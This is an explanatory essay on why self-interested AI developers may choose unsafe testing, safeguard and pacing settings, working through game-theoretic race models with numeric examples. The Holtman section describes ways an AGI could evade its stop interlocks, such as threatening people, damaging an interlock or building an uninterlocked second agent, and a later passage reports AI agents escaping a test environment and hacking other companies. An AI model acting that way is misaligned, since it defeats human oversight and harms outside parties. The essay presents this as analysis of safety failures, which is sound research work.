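# Self-interest and coordination in keeping AI developers at safe settings

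## What is a safe setting, and who chooses it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) try to limit the harm their systems could do. They test models before release, block some requests, monitor models in use and occasionally decide not to release one. Nearly all of these measures come in degrees. A company can test for a week or for six months, and a filter can block one request in ten or one in ten thousand. A safety setting is any adjustable choice of this kind, where a developer trades speed, capability or profit against risk. A setting is safe when everyone exposed to the remaining risk could accept it, including people with no stake in the company.

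A sound measure can still have a dangerous setting. The difference between a measure and its setting is easiest to see in a design simple enough to write down in full.

### An agent with three interlocks

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the independent researcher Koen Holtman (2021) specified a hypothetical AI agent with three safety interlocks, mechanisms that stop a machine when certain conditions hold. The agent is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving. It has a reward function, a rule that scores what happens in the world, and it picks the actions with the best expected score over time. Holtman worried that people would get the reward function slightly wrong, and that a powerful agent would then achieve the wrong goal very well.

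At every time step the agent is in one of two modes, go or stop. It switches to stop, and does nothing from then on, as soon as one of these conditions holds:

- someone has pressed the stop button;
- t > T_max, meaning that the agent has run for more than a fixed number of time steps;
- U_p > U_max, meaning that the agent's projected power exceeds a fixed limit.

The time limit is there in case the human overseers can no longer act. The power limit needs more explanation. U_p is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

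U_p = E(R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …)

Here R_0, R_1 and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. Holtman interprets this number as a broad measure of power, meaning the ability to achieve goals, whether through intelligence or resources. A sudden jump in U_p may mean that the agent has begun to improve faster than its overseers can react.

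An agent that seeks reward would ordinarily have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Holtman's design removes the direct reason by having the agent plan in an imaginary world where the interlocks do not exist. Pressing the off button in that world doesn't change what the agent can do next, so the best plan there puts no effort into guarding the button. The agent then takes the same action in the real world.

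Holtman also described ways the design can still fail. An agent that considers threatening people to get more paperclips made may find that threats work better if nobody can reach the button. It may damage an interlock by accident because its learned model of the world contains errors. It may also build a second agent without interlocks before U_p crosses the limit. The interlock would then stop the first agent but leave the second one running. In Holtman's view, no technique brings these risks to zero, so policy has to aim for a level of risk that is acceptable given the expected benefits.

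### How high should the limit be?

T_max and U_max are free constants. The definition of the agent works for any values, and nothing in the mathematics favours a low one.

Suppose that an agent earns one point per paperclip, makes 10 paperclips per step and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its U_p is 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000. If the owner sets U_max at 900, the agent stops at once and is useless. With a limit of 1,200, it works but stops when it foresees a way to make more than 12 paperclips per step. With a limit of 1,000,000, it can carry on until it foresees making more than 10,000 per step, and some ways of reaching that rate may be ones no bystander would have agreed to. U_p measures how much of its goal the agent can achieve, so raising the limit makes the agent both more useful to its owner and more dangerous. Raising T_max has a similar effect, because a longer run yields more paperclips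 and leaves more time for something to go wrong.

The strictest value is not always the safest. Elsewhere in the design, Holtman adds a penalty for entering a protected zone around the agent's own computer. If the penalty is too small, the agent may risk entering the zone. If it is very large, the agent has a reason to divert resources into defences around the zone, which could endanger people nearby. Someone therefore has to fund the work of finding a good value.

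"Acceptable" also leaves open whose acceptance counts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at the AI company OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper proposes that a company has developed a system responsibly if most people would consider the risks tolerable, given how severe the harm could be, and would also accept the amount of evidence behind the risk estimate. By this standard, a company that releases a barely tested system has failed even if the system turns out to be harmless. But the owner, rather than the public, sets U_max.

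### The settings that companies choose today

Holtman's agent exists on paper. The settings that AI companies adjust in practice are less tidy, but they involve the same kind of choice:

- Length of testing: how long staff and outside evaluators can examine a model before its release.
- Strictness of safeguards: how readily filters block or divert requests that could be dangerous. Stricter filters also catch more harmless requests.
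- Share of computing power spent on safety: processors that run safety experiments cannot train the next model or serve customers at the same time.
- Coverage of internal monitoring: how much of the activity of the company's own AI agents a person or another system checks.
- Pace of capability growth: how quickly the company makes its models more powerful. Slowing this growth so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development, is known as pacing.

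Testing time has shrunk in at least some cases. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, but testers of its later model o3 had only days, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources attributed this to OpenAI's wish to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. In July 2026, some outside evaluators described a similar reduction, from weeks to days, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single access point with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. These are the accounts of a few testers, and competition is only part of the explanation, because larger tests have also become very expensive to run.

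Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that two competing developers changed their safeguards in opposite directions. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities of its new Astra model to trusted testers and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's customers had complained about refusals, and its updated models would step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions. Anthropic's new setting is not necessarily less safe, since a filter that stops many harmless questions may have been badly tuned. However, customers can notice a needless refusal but have no comparable way to notice that a filter has become too lax.

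In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Real companies don't set their pace as a single number, but they do decide how much to spend on training and when to start the next model.

The company mostly makes these decisions itself. Even outside testing before release depends on its consent. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side".

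The company in turn answers to customers, governments and, increasingly, investors. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It is a public benefit corporation, which obliges it to balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. Some investors may value the shares lower for that reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz reads the filing as leaving control largely with the founders, and founders and employees together can overrule the trust that the company set up to protect its mission. The legal form therefore allows Anthropic's leaders to choose a costly safety setting but leaves that decision to them.

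### External harm

A prospectus describes the risks to people who may buy the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus to cover them. Those are risks of external harm, which is the damage from a disaster that falls on people other than the developer that caused it. Economists call it a negative externality.

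Askell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Failing brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Similarly, when a court buys biased software for assessing defendants before trial, the software harms the defendants.

A developer that bears only part of the cost of a disaster may choose a lower safety setting than is best for society. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost 100 million dollars, of which the developer would bear 10 million. Another month of testing costs 2 million and lowers the chance of the disaster by five percentage points. That month is worth 5 million to society as a whole but only half a million to the developer. A developer that counts only its own losses will skip it, even if it has no competitors.

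### When the best choice depends on a rival

Competition adds a separate difficulty, because how much a company loses by choosing a careful setting depends on what its competitors choose. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, describes them with payoff tables. In the table below, developers A and B each choose a careful or a fast setting. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. For now, it matters only which payoffs are larger, not by how much.

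| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 1, although they could each have had 3 by both being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both being fast is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. A promise to be careful does not help by itself, since each developer would gain by breaking it.

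Now suppose that rushing ahead of a careful rival brings a developer 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the rushed system may well fail and ruin the developer. Everything else stays the same.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A is fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A now does best by being careful if B is careful, but still does best by being fast if B is fast. The game therefore has two equilibria, one good for both developers and one bad for both, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

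We can calculate how much trust the good outcome requires in the stag hunt. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A then gets 3p on average from being careful and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from being fast, so being careful is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, being careful gives 3p and being fast gives 3p + 1, so being fast is better however much A trusts B. The payoffs also matter: if A got 0.5 instead of 0 for being careful alone, the required probability in the stag hunt would fall from one half to one third. Askell and colleagues list five changes that generally favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being fast alone, and a worse result when no one is careful.

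Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios based on classic games, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The case for racing to AGI often assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which we must race because the rival will race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest once the risks are counted. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a system powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be powerful enough to provoke a war or escape control, which makes the race a trust dilemma. The disagreement depends largely on how much of the danger the racer would bear and how likely it thinks that danger is.

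Developers may face no dilemma if their own share of the danger is small enough. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always unsafe earn 68 for every 59 earned by two who are always safe, as long as no disaster strikes. Mutual safety becomes better for the players only when constant unsafe play puts their own winnings at more than about a 13% risk. Below that level, neither player would gain from an agreement to stay safe, but people outside the game could still face a risk they would never have accepted.

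The payoff tables leave those people out as well. Two developers could settle on the good equilibrium of a stag hunt, where each takes as much care as suits them both, and still fall short of a safe setting. The tables also reduce a matter of degree to two options, and they show a single round, while real companies interact repeatedly. Repetition can help, because a company that cheats may face retaliation later.

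In September 2026, as the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed pacing, Fudenberg and Koh asked when profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. The same question applies to other settings, such as how long developers test and how much they monitor. Will developers who pursue only their own interest keep these settings safe while they race, and is it enough if the safer product also sells better? If not, something else has to bring the settings to a safe level, and the candidates are agreements between companies, liability and taxes, mandatory rules, inspection, and agreements between countries.

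## Why would a self-interested developer stop short of it?

A self-interested developer has two reasons to stop short of a safe setting. One is that much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others, which applies even to a developer without competitors. The other is that a rival may gain from any delay, which would apply even if a disaster hurt only the competing developers.

### Incentives that favour safety

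Companies in most industries have business reasons to make their products safe. Askell and colleagues summarise the usual economic account. Customers who can judge a product's safety pay less for a dangerous one or don't buy it. A failure damages the seller's reputation and can lead to lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good reason to avoid these consequences, even if its owners care only about profit.

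AI companies face the same consequences. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes warns investors that a failure could bring legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and a loss of trust among business customers. Rolfes expects failures to do more damage as AI agents get more autonomy and access to real systems.

Competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. A chatbot that gives a traveller bad legal advice loses the agency money or damages its reputation. Both the agency and the supplier can make such errors rarer by paying for more safety training. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer errors can take business from the others, so the agencies generally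 spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its training helps every agency but it captures only part of the benefit when it bargains with each of them over fees.

Tsoy's result covers everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. In Tsoy's model, every error harms the firm that runs the chatbot, so competition favours safety.

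The owners of an AI company may also have their own survival at stake. Anthropic told investors in its share filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A disaster on that scale would destroy the company and might kill the people who run it, so even a developer that cared about nobody else would give up something to avoid it.

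To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that AI companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

### Why these incentives are weaker in AI

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. They argue that the same pressures exist in AI but appear to be weaker, for several reasons:

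- Customers know little about the product. Few buyers can assess a complex model, just as few can assess the software that flies an aircraft. They could wait and see which systems fail, but some failures may be irreversible.
- Companies and regulators have trouble measuring the risk too. An overconfident company will spend too little on safety, and a regulator that can't assess a system may be too strict or too lenient.
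- Much of the harm falls on third parties. It may be too diffuse to pin on one company, as when people lose trust in online sources, or too large for any company or insurer to pay. Some of it may fall on future generations.
- Good rules are hard to write. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to another country.
- Progress might come in a sudden jump. A company that found itself years ahead of everyone else would depend much less on what customers thought, and the courts might be too slow to restrain it.

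Better information would help with only some of these problems. A fully informed customer would still have no selfish reason to pay more for a lower risk of harm to strangers. The point about regulation is partly out of date, because the European Union and several US states have passed AI laws since 2019. A sudden jump remains speculative, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes a participant who has seen companies in the car and chemical industries give in to these pressures too. This expert suspects the pressures will be stronger in AI because the winner may take everything.

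### A firm without competitors

An invented example shows how far a firm's own choice can be from the best one for society. A firm is about to release an AI system that, without testing, has a 4% chance of causing a disaster. Every three months of testing halves that risk and costs the firm $8 billion. A disaster would destroy the firm, which is worth $1 trillion, and cost society $50 trillion in total, including the firm's loss.

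The table shows what each additional three months of testing save on average, in billions of dollars.

| Total months of testing | Remaining risk | Saving to the firm | Saving to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1% | 10 | 500 |
| 9 | 0.5% | 5 | 250 |
| 12 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 125 |
| 15 | 0.125% | 1.3 | 63 |
| 18 | 0.063% | 0.6 | 31 |
| 21 | 0.031% | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| 24 | 0.016% | 0.2 | 7.8 |

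The first three months lower the risk by two percentage points. Two percent of the firm's $1 trillion is $20 billion, so the firm is willing to pay $8 billion for those months. The next three months save it $10 billion, which is still more than they cost. A further three months would save only $5 billion, so the firm stops at 6 months.

Society has fifty times as much to lose as the firm. For society, each step is worth its $8 billion cost until the total reaches 21 months, and the step from 21 to 24 months saves slightly less than it costs. When the firm stops at 6 months, the remaining 1% risk still means an average loss of $500 billion, of which the firm bears $10 billion.

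The best testing time for society would be shorter than 21 months if the calculation included the benefits that users lose by waiting. If users lost $100 billion for every three months of delay, each three-month step would cost society $108 billion, and the best testing time would fall to 12 months. It would fall to 6 months, when the firm stops, only if users lost more than $242 billion every three months.

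### The same firm with a rival

If there is a second firm with the same risks and costs, a disaster caused by either firm destroys the value of both. Each firm loses a further $15 billion in business for every three months it releases after its rival, and gains the same amount for every three months it releases before.

Another three months of testing now costs a firm $23 billion, of which $8 billion is for the testing and $15 billion is for ground lost to its rival. Those three months can save it at most $20 billion. Each firm therefore does best by not testing, whatever the other does, so neither tests.

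Suppose instead that the firms could bind each other to the same testing time. Neither would then lose ground to the other, so each three months of testing would again cost each firm $8 billion. The testing would also be worth twice as much to each firm, because it would lower the risk from both systems. Successive three-month steps would save each firm $40 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion. The firms would agree on 9 months, because the fourth step would save less than it cost.

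The next table compares four testing times, with amounts in billions of dollars. For simplicity, it adds the two firms' risks together and leaves out the small chance that both systems fail.

| Months tested by each firm | Chance of disaster | Average cost to each firm | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 80 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 2% | 36 | 1,032 |
| 9 | 1% | 34 | 548 |
| 21 | 0.06% | 57 | 143 |

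Both firms are much better off with 9 months of testing than with none. They would even prefer the 21 months that are best for society to no testing. But neither outcome lasts without enforcement. If one firm quietly dropped from 9 months to 0, it would save $24 billion on testing and gain $45 billion from its nine-month lead, while its own average loss from disasters would rise by only $35 billion.

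The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues call such conflicts between individual and shared interests collective action problems. These problems aren't always bad for the public. Companies in a price war would all like higher prices, but they can't agree to raise them, so their customers benefit. A race that lowers safety is different because much of the harm falls on outsiders.

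More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said in a 2026 petition that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These statements fit the example, although saying that it cannot slow down alone also gives a company an excuse not to try.

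Owners' fear for their own lives narrows the gap less than one might expect. If the owners in the example valued their survival at another $1 trillion, each firm would have $2 trillion at stake. The first three months of testing would then save each firm $40 billion, and the next three would save $20 billion. Each three months of testing costs $23 billion, so both firms would stop after the first three.

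### How much does each cause contribute?

We can compare the causes in the example by removing one at a time. If falling behind cost nothing, each firm would test for 6 months, as it would without a rival. If falling behind still cost $15 billion but each firm had to bear the full $50 trillion, it would test for 18 months, because until then each additional three months would save more than $23 billion. Harm to outsiders matters more than rivalry here, but the causes also reinforce each other, because a rival can more easily hurry a firm that bears little of the harm.

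*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the causes in a much more detailed model. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, they spend half their computing power on capabilities and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%.

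Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe, before a developer accepts it. A racing developer requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 0.25 points reflect an ordinary preference for earlier profits, 0.5 points arise because the developer ignores harm to the other two developers, and the remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the commercial prize. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

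If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each developer first had to count all the harm its own research could do to the others, the chance would fall to 33%, and then ending the contest for speed would close only the remaining part of the gap, about 39%. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

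These figures illustrate how the causes interact and do not measure the real industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the contest so that developers would race at that speed. The strong contest is therefore partly an assumption. The calculation also leaves out losses to people outside the companies and the benefits customers lose by waiting. Gan's common rule corresponds to the 9 months in the invented example, not the 21.

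### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

The example simply assumed what a lead is worth. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Many later models start from theirs, which has the following parts:

- Capability: there are n teams, and each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
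- Safety: each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Winning: each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- Disaster: the winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels have no effect.
- Payoffs: a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

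The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score, which makes little difference if capabilities range from 0 to 100 but can decide the race if they range from 0 to 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the equilibrium under three assumptions about what teams know.

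If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s on average and losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and its AI is now less safe by ε. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

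If each team knows only its own capability, x, a more capable team can choose more safety and still compete. The equilibrium safety level is s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1. The most capable team always wins, so the danger is greatest when even that team has low capability.

Finally, suppose that every team knows every capability. Let Δ be the lead in capability of the best team over the next best. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that level without tempting the runner-up to undercut it. This level falls as the lead shrinks, so a leader with a small lead has to take large risks.

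The chance of disaster follows from these safety levels:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

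Putting numbers into the formulas shows how the pieces work together:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger µ. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared technology and trust between groups.

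### Does information make a race more dangerous?

Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are always the safest in this model. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose one safety level to cover every case. Once it learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, it has a specific reason to lower that level.

Public knowledge of every team's capability can be more or less dangerous than each team knowing only its own. At full enmity, public knowledge is at least as dangerous. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, it is safer, with a risk of 42% instead of 56%. When µ is large, public knowledge is more dangerous, because a close race between the best two teams is more likely than a race in which every team is weak.

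The finding depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model to include luck. In their version, rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and take more risks when they learn that they are close. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead nearly decides the race, so public information is usually safer than private information. They recall that Albert Einstein, who had feared a German atomic bomb, later wrote that he would have done nothing for the American one if he had known that Germany would fail.

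Safety warnings can reveal capabilities too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a developer that tests an unfinished system and finds a dangerous capability. Such findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that hears the warning learns both that the technology is dangerous and that the developer has probably made a lot of progress. If there is still time to catch up, the rival may speed up. A developer that foresees this has a reason to keep quiet about a danger that others need to know about.

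Sharing discoveries has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. If all developers in Gan's model published their capability findings immediately, nobody could gain a lead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication would fall short of this because developers would publish late, keep some findings private, and also inform foreign rivals.

### Do more competitors make it worse?

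In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams raises the risk if teams know either nobody's capability or everyone's. If each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case. Each player in the model decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any player crosses an unknown threshold. The loosest player determines the danger, so a stricter player can loosen its restrictions to match without adding to it. All players therefore end up equally loose, at the level set by the player that most values winning.

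Suppose the players value winning only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and a small advantage in strength makes winning much more likely. Polborn's formula then gives even the safest equilibrium a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players, compared with 32% with five. The risk is lower with five because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to bring victory against more rivals, while losing one's own life is just as bad.

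Gan reaches the opposite conclusion. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Each developer contributes a smaller share of the total danger the more developers there are, so it has less reason to hold back. In another version, each developer adds the same amount of danger however many there are. Individual developers may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

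The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how developers' risks combine. A merger of two AI companies might therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether a disaster is more likely to come from many separate sources or from the least careful company.

### How realistic is the race?

The Armstrong model has one winner, and the race ends when that team builds its AI. But several companies now sell advanced AI, and Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be an endless race to stay ahead. They also note that companies entering a market later often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If being early is worth little, developers have much less reason to rush.

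The problem can arise even without a single winner. Polborn's results also hold if the players divide the market and stronger technology earns a larger share. The danger increases if the losers can cause disasters too, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes riskier as the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a lagging country that is far from capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

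Safety also always slows a team down in the Armstrong model, because each point of safety takes a point off the team's score. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer. For some safety work this tax is small or even negative. Travel agencies pay for chatbots that make fewer mistakes, and unsafe systems can also cause delays. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported.

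A self-interested developer will do safety work anyway if it gains more from the work than it gives up. The model is better understood as describing the rest, such as the last months of testing in the invented example, which mostly benefit others. If much safety work also speeds up development, the model overstates the danger, but it still applies to any precautions that burden the developer more than they help it.

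The assumption that each team chooses its safety level only once is harder to accept. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a real race might reach the equilibrium gradually, as each team cuts its safety a little in response to the others. But a gradual race would give teams time to notice warning signs, or to become more careful as their systems grew more powerful. They could also stop on condition that others stop.

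Some company leaders say they would do that. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both and point out that a model of a race in which everyone chooses once leaves out how firms observe one another and coordinate over time. In their own model, firms can see when a rival stops and respond to it, which gives each firm a reason to stop that teams in the Armstrong model lack.

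## Can fear of a shared disaster be enough to slow a race?

If a disaster would ruin every competitor, a company that slows down may see its rival slow down too, because both fear the same loss. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when this fear is enough to keep development safe without a contract or a regulator.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. The rest of the model works as follows:

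- Capability: a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. With time in years, a firm that runs at full speed for a year gains one year of progress.
- Safety threshold: this is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and the firms cannot change it.
- Hazard rate: this is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold it is positive, and it either stays constant or rises with the distance.
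- Disaster: a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Before a disaster, firm 1 earns profit at the rate e^(αA_1 − βA_2), where A_1 and A_2 are the two firms' capabilities. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Firm 1 tries to maximise the expected value of all its future profits:

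V_1 = ∫ e^(−rt) · e^(−Λ(t)) · e^(αA_1(t) − βA_2(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

The first factor discounts later profits at rate r. The second is the chance that no disaster has happened by time t, where Λ(t) is the cumulative hazard up to then.

In this model, only the more advanced firm affects the danger, so a firm that is level or behind cannot make anyone safer by slowing down alone. Capabilities above the threshold also remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up.

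### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand:

- Two level firms below the threshold race up to it. They then both advance at speed g, which keeps them exactly on the threshold and free of risk.
- Two level firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety research catches up. If they are far above it, waiting would cost them too much, and they race.
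- A firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead chooses the most profitable moment to slow down and let its rival catch up, or keeps racing if that pays better.

An equilibrium here must hold from every position, including positions that the firms would never reach by following it. If the hazard rate is constant above the threshold, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

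- With a hazard below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- With a hazard between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- With a hazard above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth the danger to them. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to a weighted average of the hazard over the course of a race.

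### An example in years

To illustrate the middle case, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, without fixing the unit of time. If one unit is ten years, a year of a firm's own progress adds about 20% to its profit, a year of its rival's progress reduces it by about 10%, and the firm discounts future profits at 30% a year. Safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. The two cutoffs are then hazards of 5% and 10% a year.

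Suppose the hazard above the threshold is 9% a year, so a race has a 59% chance of ending in disaster within ten years. If two level firms on the threshold both pace, their profits grow by 5% a year without risk, and the value to each is 1 / (0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profit. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year but they face the hazard, so the value to each is 1 / (0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or 3.45 years. Both firms therefore prefer pacing together to racing each other.

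Suppose one firm is at the threshold with a one-year lead. If it slows to half speed, its rival catches up in two years. The table shows how much each option is worth to the leader, in years of its current profit.

| Hazard a year | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows, and rival slows once level | Leader slows, but rival never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.35 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| 9% | 3.45 | 3.70 | 3.40 |
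| 12% | 3.13 | 3.70 | 3.22 |

The leader races at 3% and slows down at 12%, whatever it expects its rival to do. At 9%, slowing down is more profitable only if the rival will eventually do the same, so the firms are in a stag hunt. A 17% chance that the rival responds is enough for the leader to slow down, because it would gain 0.25 years of profit if the rival responds and lose 0.05 if it doesn't.

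A threat can also keep two level firms on the threshold. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either departs. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat works if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Their proof also covers many other profit formulas.

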